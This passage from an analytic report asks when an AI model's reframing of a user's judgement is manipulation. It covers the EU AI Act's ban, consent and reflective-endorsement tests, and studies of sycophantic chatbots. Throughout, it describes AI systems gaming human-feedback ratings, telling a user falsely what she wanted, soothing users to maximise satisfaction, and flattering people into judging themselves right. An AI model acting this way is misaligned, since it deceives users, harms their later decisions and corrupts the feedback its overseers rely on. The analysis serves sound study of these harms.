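Message C can't be justified this way. The woman would have to agree to let the assistant misstate what she used to want, and she would then have reason to doubt everything it told her about her past. If an influence works only on people who would refuse it once they understood it, the objection that disclosure would make it ineffective is a reason not to use it.

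### How the EU AI Act draws the line

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, list four conditions that must all be met for the ban in Article 5(1)(a) to apply.

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
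2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

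The Commission reads the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques as covering a system that picks them up without any human intending it to. Its examples include a system that has learned to game reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer that trains on later ratings therefore can't rely on its good intentions. There is an exception for merely incidental manipulative behaviour, provided the developer has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

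Consent matters because it is part of making an informed decision, though it isn't one of the four conditions itself. According to the Commission, an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. The Commission gives the example of an app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. The app isn't manipulative if it is open about this and users freely choose it. They have consented to a kind of influence without having to notice each instance of it. The doctor's advance request would work the same way.

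*Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, does not restrict lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as obtaining explicit consent from patients or their legal representatives. It also warns that people who are aware of a manipulative technique may still be unable to resist it, so telling users about an influence doesn't automatically make it acceptable.

The Commission's example of a chatbot that helps people stop smoking is harder to reconcile with an emphasis on consent. The chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards healthier habits. The ban doesn't cover it because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the long-term benefit outweighs it. The Commission doesn't mention whether users agreed to the techniques. As with the colonoscopy patients, a medical benefit can settle whether anyone suffered harm without showing whether they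 consented.

The guidelines aren't binding. The Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 without loosening the ban on manipulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

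The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it have applied only since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). A year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them, so there was little enforcement practice to learn from.

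In the same report, from May 2026, the Commission considered self-help therapy chatbots that aren't medical devices. It concluded that Article 5 might already cover the most harmful ones, and that most of the others aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which carry stricter duties. It plans to gather more evidence before proposing any change.

Under these rules, message C looks like a deceptive technique because it is false. It would also distort a decision if it led the woman to drop her claim for a refund. Whether losing €1,800 counts as significant harm is less clear. The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting a harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The loss might not be significant for one well-off customer, but it might be if the assistant did the same to thousands of people who were short of money.

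If message C only raises her rating, Article 5 probably doesn't apply, because she has made no decision that harms anyone. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) identified a similar gap in the draft Act and urged lawmakers to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour, since each influences the other. The Commission's guidelines partly do this by covering interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, but Article 5 still requires significant harm.

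EU consumer law has no such threshold. It prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. An assistant that talks a customer out of claiming a refund could therefore break consumer law without breaching Article 5. It might do so with either message C or a carefully timed message A.

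## Fourth test: would the person endorse the change on reflection?

Consent has to come before an influence, and nobody asked the woman with the useless certificate for her consent. An assessor can still explain to her afterwards how and why her view of the course changed, and ask whether she approves. If she does, she has endorsed the change on reflection.

This test is attractive because it leaves the verdict to the person whose judgement changed. The assessor doesn't have to decide which feelings fit a loss of €1,800, or whether skills matter more than certificates. The test also allows for changes that nobody could have agreed to in advance. A client who ends therapy with a different view of her father may be sure that she now sees him more clearly, even though she would have refused to discuss him on the first day.

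Successful manipulation also produces approval. After message C, the woman believes the course gave her what she wanted, and she would probably say so if asked. If the test relied only on her approval, an assistant would do better on it the more completely it changed her mind.

### The assistant that soothes Alice

Carroll and colleagues, whose model of changing standards includes the example of Bob and his conspiracy theories, begin with a more ordinary case. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Both Alices have a claim on the assistant. The later one will eat the meal, but the earlier one foresaw this request and asked the assistant to refuse it.

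Carroll and colleagues then add that the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her and supports her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what it did, though at the start she would have been horrified and called it manipulation.

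Because her satisfaction is genuine, the assessor can't reply that she must be secretly unhappy. Carroll and colleagues don't say what happens to her health. If it gets worse, the assessor would have a good reason to object, but one based on her medical results rather than her approval.

*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) examines a similar case described by the philosopher John Rawls. A psychiatrist is considering a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. He says the treatment is permissible because the patient will be glad of it later, but the only reason he can give for why she will be glad is that he will have treated her. Howard calls this a bad form of bootstrapping, because the treatment produces the approval that is supposed to justify it.

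Howard nevertheless thinks Rawls rejects later approval too quickly. Every value has some cause, and children who come to love music often do so because their parents made them take piano lessons. Their approval can still count if they have reasons for it that don't depend on having been forced to take the lessons, such as the pleasure of playing. The psychiatrist's patient might have reasons of this kind too. The assessor therefore has to find out what reasons Alice would give for approving.

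### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often guide their choices by what they expect to approve of later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, so she concludes that she should work. The same reasoning, though it seems sensible here, would also recommend a drug that made her choose terribly and feel happy about every choice.

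The drug is easy to exclude because the gladness it causes is unreasonable. Harman also excludes gladness based on misleading evidence, which would rule out message C. The obvious fix is to count later approval only when it is reasonable and well informed.

Harman argues that even reasonable, informed endorsement afterwards doesn't show that a choice was right. In Harman's example, a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad she went ahead, and her gladness will be reasonable and informed. Yet she should wait until she is older. Harman argues that loving a particular child makes it reasonable to prefer that the child exists, even for a mother who admits that her life would have gone better otherwise. The girl doesn't love the child yet, so she lacks that reason when she decides.

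Harman rejects Reflection for Desires, the principle that people should already prefer whatever they reasonably expect to prefer later, provided that the later preference will be reasonable and they will be at least as well placed to judge then as now. A similar principle might hold for beliefs, because a belief is always supposed to be true, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change as people come to love different things.

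Harman's longest example is more controversial. Hearing parents decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and are later glad, because they love the person their child has become. Harman thinks they are reasonable to be glad but should still have chosen the implant. Howard doubts that being deaf is worse than being hearing, but agrees that the parents' later gladness doesn't show they chose well. The criticism of the reasoning therefore doesn't depend on whether being deaf is worse.

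In the bookkeeping case, suppose the woman starts keeping the accounts for a small theatre, makes friends there and comes to love the work. She is now glad she took the course, and reasonably so, but the assistant was still careless not to tell her to check with the employer. Howard makes the same distinction with a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be happy about the money without thinking the gamble was justified. A rating form with only one score makes it hard to express both opinions.

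For the same reason, satisfied customers may be poor guides for others. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman considers the objection that parents can't reliably advise others on having children because they are so glad their own children exist.

### Comparing the futures that didn't happen

An assistant that expects its user's approval is reasoning about someone else, in the form "You'll be glad I did it." Howard's most striking example of this reasoning comes from the Fratellini family of circus clowns. An elderly member of the family said on French television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The son blessed his father for it and regretted that some people now "take a poor view of that sort of thing".

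As an old man, the son seems to approve wholeheartedly of what his father did, because he values being a clown. Howard argues that the father, in reasoning from this approval, would consider only the future in which he breaks the boy's legs, and not what the son would think if he left them alone. In that future, the son would presumably be appalled to learn what his father had considered. Howard concludes that a person's later attitudes can help justify a decision made for them, but only if whoever makes it considers all the relevant futures.

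An assessor can make the same comparison with the three messages. If the assistant sends message C, the woman approves. If it sends nothing and someone later shows her message C as something it might have sent, she will probably be offended. She approves only if the message has already changed her view. Message A gives the opposite result. If the assistant keeps quiet and she discovers the four modules a year later, she will probably wish it had told her.

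### Whose standards count when a person changes

The comparison is harder when the versions of a person have different values and neither is mistaken about the facts. One option is to give the earlier standards priority, as the initial-reward objective does. That would protect Alice, but it has the same drawback as in the case where Bob was already a conspiracy theorist. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

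Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write poems long after he had come to hate it.

Parfit thought that the reasons people will have in the future already have some authority over them now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks this is only sometimes true. That seems fair, since the would-be poet should give some weight to his future misery, but a student who expects to grow more selfish with age has no reason to be more selfish now.

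In her work on transformative experience, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, may change what people value in ways they can't imagine beforehand. If so, people are badly placed to judge the change in advance, and afterwards they judge it by values that the experience created. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have applied this to nudges. Governments and companies often defend nudges by saying that people are better off "as judged by themselves", but that defence is hard to use when the nudge changes how people judge.

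Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person making a choice should use a weighted average of the values held by their past, present and future selves. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to have children or change careers, but it doesn't solve the assessor's problem, because an assistant could make the average favor a change by altering the values of the later selves. The assessor could ignore any self produced by manipulation, but would first have to know which changes were manipulation.

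A bookkeeping course rarely changes a person as much as these examples do, and most changes that an assistant makes to a customer's judgement will also be smaller. But the examples show that the assessor can't decide just by siding with the person's earlier or later self, because how the person came to change also matters.

### Asking about the process as well as the result

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that people act freely when they identify with the desires that move them. Someone addicted to a drug may want it and also wish she didn't. If she takes it, she acts against the desire she identifies with. Frankfurt thought it didn't matter how a person came to identify with a desire. On that view, Alice's contentment is fully her own, because she has no wish to go back to worrying.

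Historical accounts of autonomy reject this. John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), proposed three conditions for a desire to be a person's own:

- She did not resist the process that produced it when she paid attention to that process, or would not have resisted if she had.
- Nothing that impairs self-reflection explains why she did not resist.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

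Under the last two conditions, Alice's approval doesn't count if the influence has damaged her ability to give it. An assistant that kept her too soothed to think about her health would fail the second condition, even if she was very pleased with it.

Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, makes a related distinction between judging a change by what it alters and judging it by the process that produced it. If a hypnotist makes someone dislike apples, the dislike is inauthentic, even though apples are not an important part of who that person is. If a hypnotist talks someone out of their life's plans, the loss is of the same kind but worse. Judging a change by what it alters has another drawback, because a rule that people should keep their core values would require a thoroughly bad person not to improve.

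Christman's original conditions can be too strict about how a trait was formed. A man whose harsh father made him punctual might have resisted at every stage if he could have, but he may still want to be punctual now that he knows how it happened. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman shifted the question to whether a person who reflects on how a trait came about would feel alienated from it. The man can condemn his father's methods without wanting to disown the habit.

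A critic can object that this test is still circular, because a strong enough influence could also change what people think of the process that changed their views. Bob, once converted, might say that the conspiracy theories woke him up and that he wishes he had seen them sooner. Christman can answer that Bob's reflection is impaired, but the assessor has to establish this independently of Bob's approval, and can do so only by checking whether what the system showed him was true and how it influenced him. Those are the first two tests, so reflective endorsement can't replace them.

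Historical accounts also set a standard that is hard to meet, since hardly anyone can trace how they came by most of their values. That is less of a problem here because the assessor is asking about one change, over a few weeks, in a logged conversation.

### The repaired test

For the woman's approval to count, four conditions should hold.

1. She knows what changed and how. She has seen her original request, the assistant's messages and an explanation of why it sent them, including the use of her ratings in training.
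2. She can think about it freely. She isn't talking to the assistant at the time, she can take a few days, and she has her earlier standard in front of her as well as the new one.
3. She approves of her new judgement and can give a reason for it that doesn't depend on the influence having worked.
4. She also accepts the way the assistant brought the judgement about.

These conditions are stricter than the disclosure test, because a change can survive disclosure even if the person doesn't want it. For example, she may still feel oddly grateful to the assistant after reading why it cheered her up, but wish she didn't.

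Message A should pass. She can say that the modules save her work on the exam, which is true whatever the assistant's motives were. She may wonder what else it left out, but she is unlikely to object to hearing a relevant fact.

When she sees the ratings of 2.0 and 3.5 side by side, she may well want to keep the comfort message B gave her but take back the higher rating. She was miserable that evening and the message helped, which is a good reason to approve of feeling better but not to rate the advice higher.

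The first condition is a problem for Message C, because seeing her original request shows her that she wanted the certificate. She may then return to her old standard and reject the change. Or she may decide that learning to keep accounts was worth the money even without the certificate. That decision is legitimate, but she is making it now, knowing the facts. It doesn't endorse the assistant's having told her that this was what she wanted all along.

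She could also say that she was happier believing it. If she still means this after a few days' thought, she has dropped her own complaint, and it would be presumptuous to insist on one for her. But the message was still false, and the assistant could not have known that she would forgive it.

Alice's case has no single answer under these conditions. If she were shown her first request and told why the assistant soothed her, she might say that worrying about food was spoiling her life and that she is glad to be rid of it. Or she might ask for her blood test results and stop ordering fast food. People differ about such things, so a test that depends on their approval should sometimes give different results.

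### What people thought of AI rewrites of their own stories

Yang and colleagues came close to asking people whether they endorsed a reframing when they tested their tool for rewriting stressful stories. Participants answered questions about their feelings and the text after writing their own story, and again after reading GPT-4o's version.

| Measure | Average change | Participants who moved in that direction (of 28) |
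|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion (1 to 5) | −0.61 | 17 |
| Intensity of emotion (1 to 10) | −1.39 | 21 |
| Positive emotion (1 to 5) | +0.05 | 9 |
| Fit with the person they want to be (1 to 5) | +0.61 | 15 |
| Fit with the person they are now (1 to 5) | −1.29 | 19 |
| Feeling that the text is their own (1 to 5) | −1.93 | 22 |

Most participants felt less bad after reading the text, but most also found it less like themselves. A fall in distress is therefore poor evidence that a person endorses the reframing that caused it. A company that measured only emotion would have counted the tool as a success.

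The fall in ownership is the largest change on a five-point scale but also the least surprising, because participants were comparing their own text with one a machine had written. The fall in fit with the current self is more informative, because another person's words can describe someone well. But both questions were about the text. The study did not measure whether participants now judged the stressful event differently, or whether they approved of any such change.

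The interviews come closer to showing whether people endorsed the change on reflection. One woman accepted the AI's version as an alternative, calling it "one valid interpretation" and saying it had reminded her that even her own experience could look different from another angle. Another participant crossed out a statement that they would "commit" to embracing a unique identity, because it sounded more certain than they felt. A third corrected a passage where the tool had got the story wrong.

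Several participants objected to the first-person voice. One asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" because she felt the tool was giving her tasks in her own name. Another was open to suggestions from a different voice "as long as it doesn't pretend to be me". Message C has a similar flaw, though it is in the second person, because it tells the woman what she wanted instead of suggesting what she might value now. Other participants liked the first person because it felt natural or less judgmental, so whether people endorse a reframing doesn't depend on the voice alone.

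The study's best evidence of endorsement is the rise in fit with the aspired self. One participant said the rewritten story showed a way of thinking that would help them become the person they wanted to be. But an ideal can also be a burden. One man said the rewrite gave him unrealistic expectations, and another participant said that so much positivity made "my dark side seem even darker". Yang and colleagues suggest that people should help create the ideal, for example by stating their values first or choosing among several versions. That would also give the assessor a record of the user's standards from before the reframing.

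The sample and study design limit what anyone can conclude. All but one of the participants were graduate students, all were between 18 and 34, and none reported a current mental-health diagnosis. Each took part in a single session of about an hour in the summer of 2024, and there was no comparison group. They knew that an AI had rewritten their stories, but the tool hid the steps in which it looked for distorted thinking and challenged it. There was no follow-up a month later. If the new version had come to feel like their own by then, it would have been hard to tell whether they agreed with it or had forgotten where it came from.

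### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, which found above-average ratings for potentially harmful conversations with Claude, looked for approval and regret on a much larger scale. Besides the rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million ordinary ones from a week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. The second criterion is close to what Christman means by alienation.

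A transcript rarely shows what someone's deeper values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate that potential in each conversation, from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%.

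Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had happened. In about 1 in 2,100, a user adopted a distorted belief, and in about 1 in 5,600, a user took an action that didn't fit their values. The second group includes the users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, often immediately. They wrote things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some had lost the relationship or been blocked.

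These users had asked for the drafts. In its summary of the study, Anthropic stresses that people were mostly not passive victims of manipulation, because they asked "what should I do?" and accepted the answer. They had agreed to the help, at least in a general way, but still rejected the result. Their complaint was partly about the outcome, but "it wasn't me" is also a complaint about the process, because they had let someone else speak for them where they wanted to speak for themselves.

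The false beliefs in the first group included elaborate conspiracies and secret surveillance. Users thanked Claude with phrases such as "you've opened my eyes", and some ended relationships or lost money because of what they believed. Bob would approve in the same way, so an assessor can't treat thanks as endorsement without checking the facts.

The way the researchers found these cases partly explains why users with distorted beliefs gave high ratings and users who took distorted actions gave low ones. The main sign of a distorted belief was that the user had accepted it, often with enthusiasm. One of the main signs of a distorted action was an expression of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs down. The study therefore can't show how often people regret acting on bad advice, or how often they eventually realize that a belief is false.

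Distorted value judgements are the closest match to message C, which changes the standard a person judges by. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases in the December sample, but they warn against reading this as good news, because their method can detect a case only if the user recognises the harm and says so in the same conversation. Some cases appeared among the conversations that users had rated, and these received below-average ratings, presumably from people who had noticed the harm.

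People who rate conversations may also differ from other users, because, as Anthropic points out, people tend to leave ratings when something has gone notably well or badly. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. If someone gave a thumbs up to a message Claude wrote, sent it, and later regretted it without telling Claude, they would appear in the data as a satisfied user.

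## Fifth test: what does the change do to later decisions?

The people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted may have written the next one themselves because of that regret. Unpleasant appraisals often contain information people need for their next choice. The woman with the useless certificate is annoyed that the assistant didn't tell her to check with the employer, and ashamed that she didn't ring first. If a message removes both feelings, she may follow the next piece of advice just as readily and again forget to ring first.

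To apply the fifth test, the assessor lists the decisions that the user's view of the course is likely to affect: whether to claim a refund, whether to buy another course and how far to trust the assistant. The assessor then asks whether the change in the user's view makes those decisions better or worse, judged by the user's own goals.

### The price of a second course

Suppose the assistant recommends a second course. If the employer accepts its certificate, she will be €1,200 better off after paying the fee. If not, she will lose €1,800. When the chance of acceptance is p, the expected value of buying is:

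1,200p − 1,800(1 − p) = 3,000p − 1,800

The second course's true chance of success is 0.4, so on average she would lose €600 by buying it. While she remembers the first course as a failure, she estimates the chance about right and doesn't buy. After message C persuades her that the first course gave her what she wanted, she credits the assistant with a success and puts the second course's chance at 0.7.

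| Chance she believes in | Value the course seems to have | What she does | Her true expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −€600 | Doesn't buy | €0 |
| 0.55 | −€150 | Doesn't buy | €0 |
| 0.70 | +€300 | Buys | −€600 |

The course breaks even at a chance of 0.6. If a message raises her estimate from 0.4 to 0.55, the estimate becomes less accurate, but she still turns the course down and loses no money. A much smaller change, from 0.59 to 0.61, would lead her to take the course and cost her the full €600. The size of a change in someone's judgement is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, and the assessor has to know which decision is coming and how close the person is to deciding differently.

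She could also phone the employer before buying. If the call gives her a reliable answer, she buys only when the employer will accept the certificate. Her average gain is then €480 (0.4 × €1,200), which is €1,080 better than buying without asking. Even if she believed the chance of acceptance was 0.7, the call would look worth making, provided she thought of it. But the refusal is what would remind her to phone, and after message C she no longer sees it as a problem. Someone who thinks she buys courses mainly to learn may not ask about certificates.

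Message A should leave her estimate at 0.4, because the four modules have no bearing on whether her employer will accept a different certificate. If her estimate rises anyway because she feels better about the assistant in general, the assistant can correct this by telling her that the modules have no bearing on her employer's decision.

### When relief improves a decision

Blame can also make people decide badly. In her thought record, the woman wrote "I can't be trusted with money." Suppose she hears of a third course with the same costs and benefits, whose certificate is on the employer's published list. The true chance of acceptance is 0.9, so buying the course is worth €900 on average. But because she thinks anything she chooses will go wrong, she puts the chance at 0.5, expects to lose €300 on average, and turns the course down. A friend who helps her see that she made one mistake,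 and isn't generally hopeless with money, improves her expected result by €900.

Some of her self-blame was warranted, though. She did fail to ring, and she can avoid doing that again. A reframing that removed all the blame would help her with the third course but hurt her with the second. The balanced thought in her record does better, because it leaves out the judgment of her character but includes the mistake.

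An assessor will rarely know the true chances as exactly as in these examples, but can often still tell whether a message has removed a warning the person needs or a fear she has no reason for.

### Situations people can change

Whether reappraisal helps seems to depend partly on whether the person can change the situation. Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*, measured how good 170 people were at reappraisal, how severe and controllable their recent stress was, and how depressed they were. Being better at reappraisal went with less depression among people whose stress was beyond their control, but with more depression among people who could have changed their situation.

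A likely explanation is that feeling better about a problem weakens the motive to fix it. The study can't establish this, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to reappraise, and depression may make controllable problems harder to deal with. The journal also published a *Corrigendum*, which anyone using the paper's exact figures should check.

Other studies have found similar results. The review *Psychological Resilience* describes several in which reappraisal was associated with better coping when people had little control over their situation, but was unrelated to coping or associated with worse coping when they had more control. In a study of daily life, people who reappraised situations they could control tended to have lower well-being, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Individuals' Well-Being Linked With When and How They Manage Emotions*.

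The woman can't undo the employer's refusal, but she can still claim a refund. If a claim has a 30% chance of recovering the €1,800, it is worth €540 on average, less an hour or two of trouble. A comforting message that stops her from claiming costs her that money. After the refund deadline, the same message can't cost her the refund, though it may still affect what she buys next. An assessor should therefore check what the user could still have done when the message arrived.

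### Charitable views in good and bad marriages

The severity of the problem also seems to matter. In *Evaluating Benevolent Cognitions as a Strategy of Relationship Maintenance*, McNulty, O'Mara and Karney (2008) followed 251 newly married couples for up to four years in two studies. They looked at how far spouses explained each other's bad behaviour charitably or kept it from affecting their view of the marriage as a whole.

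At any one time, spouses in troubled marriages were more satisfied if they took the charitable view. But over the years, the satisfaction of those who took it fell faster, because their problems got worse. Only the healthier marriages benefited in the long run. A researcher who had asked the troubled couples for a single rating would have concluded that the charitable view was good for them. A company could make the same mistake if it collects only one rating, even if it waits a few weeks after giving its advice.

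*Positively Biased Appraisals in Everyday Life* (O'Mara, McNulty and Karney, 2011) compared spouses' ratings of their own problems with an interviewer's ratings. Interviewers talked to each spouse separately about problems such as money, work and health, and then the spouse and the interviewer each rated how stressful the problems were. The researchers treated spouses as positively biased if they rated their problems as milder than the interviewer's rating would predict. Spouses reported symptoms of depression every six months for four years.

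Positive bias predicted fewer symptoms among people with mild problems and more symptoms among people with severe ones. In the second study, changes in people's problems accounted for the changes in their symptoms. This fits the idea that people who play down an unpaid bill do less about it, while playing down a silly quarrel does them no harm.

The 2011 paper uses the same samples as the 2008 one, so it adds a new outcome but isn't an independent confirmation. Neither paper reports an experiment, and spouses who play down severe problems may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure. The accuracy of the interviewers' ratings also depends on what people told them.

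*A brief intervention to promote conflict reappraisal* (Finkel and colleagues, 2013) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment in which some couples did a short exercise in reappraising their conflicts. Marital quality fell in both groups during the first year, before the exercise. In the second year it kept falling in the control group but stopped falling among couples who did the exercise, because their conflicts distressed them less. Perhaps people can become calmer about a quarrel without deciding that the problem behind it is small. Or some badly troubled couples may have done worse, even though the average didn't. Reappraising a problem that people could act on did not harm these couples on average, so an assessor shouldn't treat every such reframing as a danger.

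### Reappraisal and political action

People who feel less angry about an injustice may also do less about it. *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2018) tested this in six samples totalling 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters. Participants reported how much they had reappraised the result, or news footage of Donald Trump, and how much political action they had taken or planned, such as protesting, donating or contacting representatives.

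In all six samples, people who reappraised more, or more successfully, reported less political action. The average association was fairly weak, at −0.21, where 0 is no link and −1 is a perfect negative one. When the researchers asked people in one sample two months later what they had actually done, the association was even weaker and no longer statistically significant in the main analysis.

In the last two samples, the researchers randomly chose who would reappraise. Half the participants watched footage of Trump's first 100 days after reading suggestions such as "When we look back on this in 20 years, it will be a blip." The other half received instructions to immerse themselves in their feelings.

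| | Told to reappraise | Told to feel it fully |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion, first experiment (1 to 7) | 3.71 | 4.22 |
| Negative emotion, second experiment (1 to 7) | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| Planned political action, first experiment (0 to 88) | 16.5 | 14.9 |
| Planned political action, second experiment (0 to 88) | 16.9 | 16.6 |

Reappraisal reduced negative emotion by about 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect, but it did not reduce planned action overall. Ford and colleagues argue that it reduced planned action indirectly, because it lowered negative emotion and people with less negative emotion planned to do less. They suggest that the instruction may also have annoyed some participants into planning to do more, which cancelled out the indirect reduction. That is possible, but they didn't measure annoyance, and the link between emotion and planned action is only a correlation.

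A user who receives message B is in much the same position as the participants who read that Trump would be a blip, because in both cases someone else offers the reappraisal. But the association with less action comes from people who reappraised to different degrees, often without prompting. A newer study, *Political Is Personal* (Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar, 2026), has the same limitation. In its five-wave survey of 1,188 people around the 2024 election, those who managed their emotions successfully felt better but intended to do less.

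Two bargaining studies that Ford and colleagues describe are closer to the refund case. In one, people received take-it-or-leave-it offers of a share of some money, and those who reappraised accepted more of the unfair offers. In the other, people who reappraised while making the offers made more unfair ones, because they felt less guilty. A customer who has calmed down may similarly accept a €50 voucher for a loss of €1,800.

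### Talking over a real conflict with a flattering AI

The experiments described so far didn't use an AI system. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a flattering one could change how people judged something they had done. Each of 800 Americans recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had left someone out or interfered in someone else's business, and discussed it over eight exchanges with one of two randomly assigned chatbots. Both ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. The other had instructions to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to the team's 2025 preprint of the same title.

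Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship by saying how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves.

| Rating after the conversation | Flattering chatbot compared with disapproving one | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (1 to 7) | +1.04 | +25% |
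| Willingness to repair the relationship (1 to 7) | −0.49 | −10% |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies (1 to 7) | +0.46 | +9% |
| Trust in its ability (0 to 7) | +0.43 | +8% |
| Trust in its morals (0 to 7) | +0.45 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again (1 to 7) | +0.61 | +13% |

One conversation changed how people judged a past event, what they meant to do next and how they rated the chatbot. Training on those ratings would reward the chatbot that left people less willing to apologise.

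Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Its replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be part of how it influenced participants. The second test would count these omissions against the chatbot even if everything it said was true.

Cheng and colleagues found larger effects in two experiments with 1,605 people, who read about a conflict and imagined themselves as the person online readers had judged to be in the wrong. Participants who read a flattering reply rated themselves 2.07 points more in the right in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. In letters to the other person in the story, half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one. Half the participants in the second experiment believed that a human had written the reply.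 They trusted it more than the other half did, but it affected both groups' judgement of the conflict about equally.

The comparison chatbot disapproved of everyone, so the live experiment can't show how much of the one-point gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the 800 conflicts either. But participants were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have been about equally at fault on average, and at least one must have misjudged itself. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, minutes after the chat, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

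### Follow-up experiments in 2026

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, and most of the original researchers worked on it. In the study, 2,610 people discussed real conflicts with a flattering chatbot. Everyone got the flattering version, so the study repeats the original set-up but not the original comparison. Instead, it varied the banner above the chat. Some people saw no banner, and some saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI. Others read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", in some cases with a further warning about harm to relationships and well-being.

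The notice about AI made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to want to use it again, but people still felt just as understood and cared for. Compared with people who saw no banner, those who saw the stronger warnings were not significantly less sure of being right or more willing to repair the relationship.

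The researchers decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations. Their results rule out a benefit of that size for some of the repair comparisons, but not for people's belief that they were right, which the warnings could have reduced by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The safest reading is that the warnings did little or nothing for people's judgement.

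The warnings in the DISARM experiment worked much better than the banner, perhaps because they flagged particular phrases, while a banner stays the same whatever the chatbot writes. People probably also find it harder to discount praise for their own behaviour than a claim about a topic on which they have no firm opinion. The banner experiment gives assessors a reason to be cautious about ratings, since a user may rate an assistant lower after learning that it flatters people and still act on what it said.

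Other work from 2026 suggests the effects can go beyond a single quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which flattering AI made people less satisfied with their real social interactions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), such effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, so developers can't assume that protecting an obviously vulnerable minority will be enough.

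### Good results from a bad influence

Suppose the woman buys the second course after message C and the employer accepts the certificate, as it will in four cases out of ten. She is €1,200 better off and grateful. But buying was still a bad bet, and message C was still false. An assessor can allow for luck by looking at many customers, who lose €600 on average.

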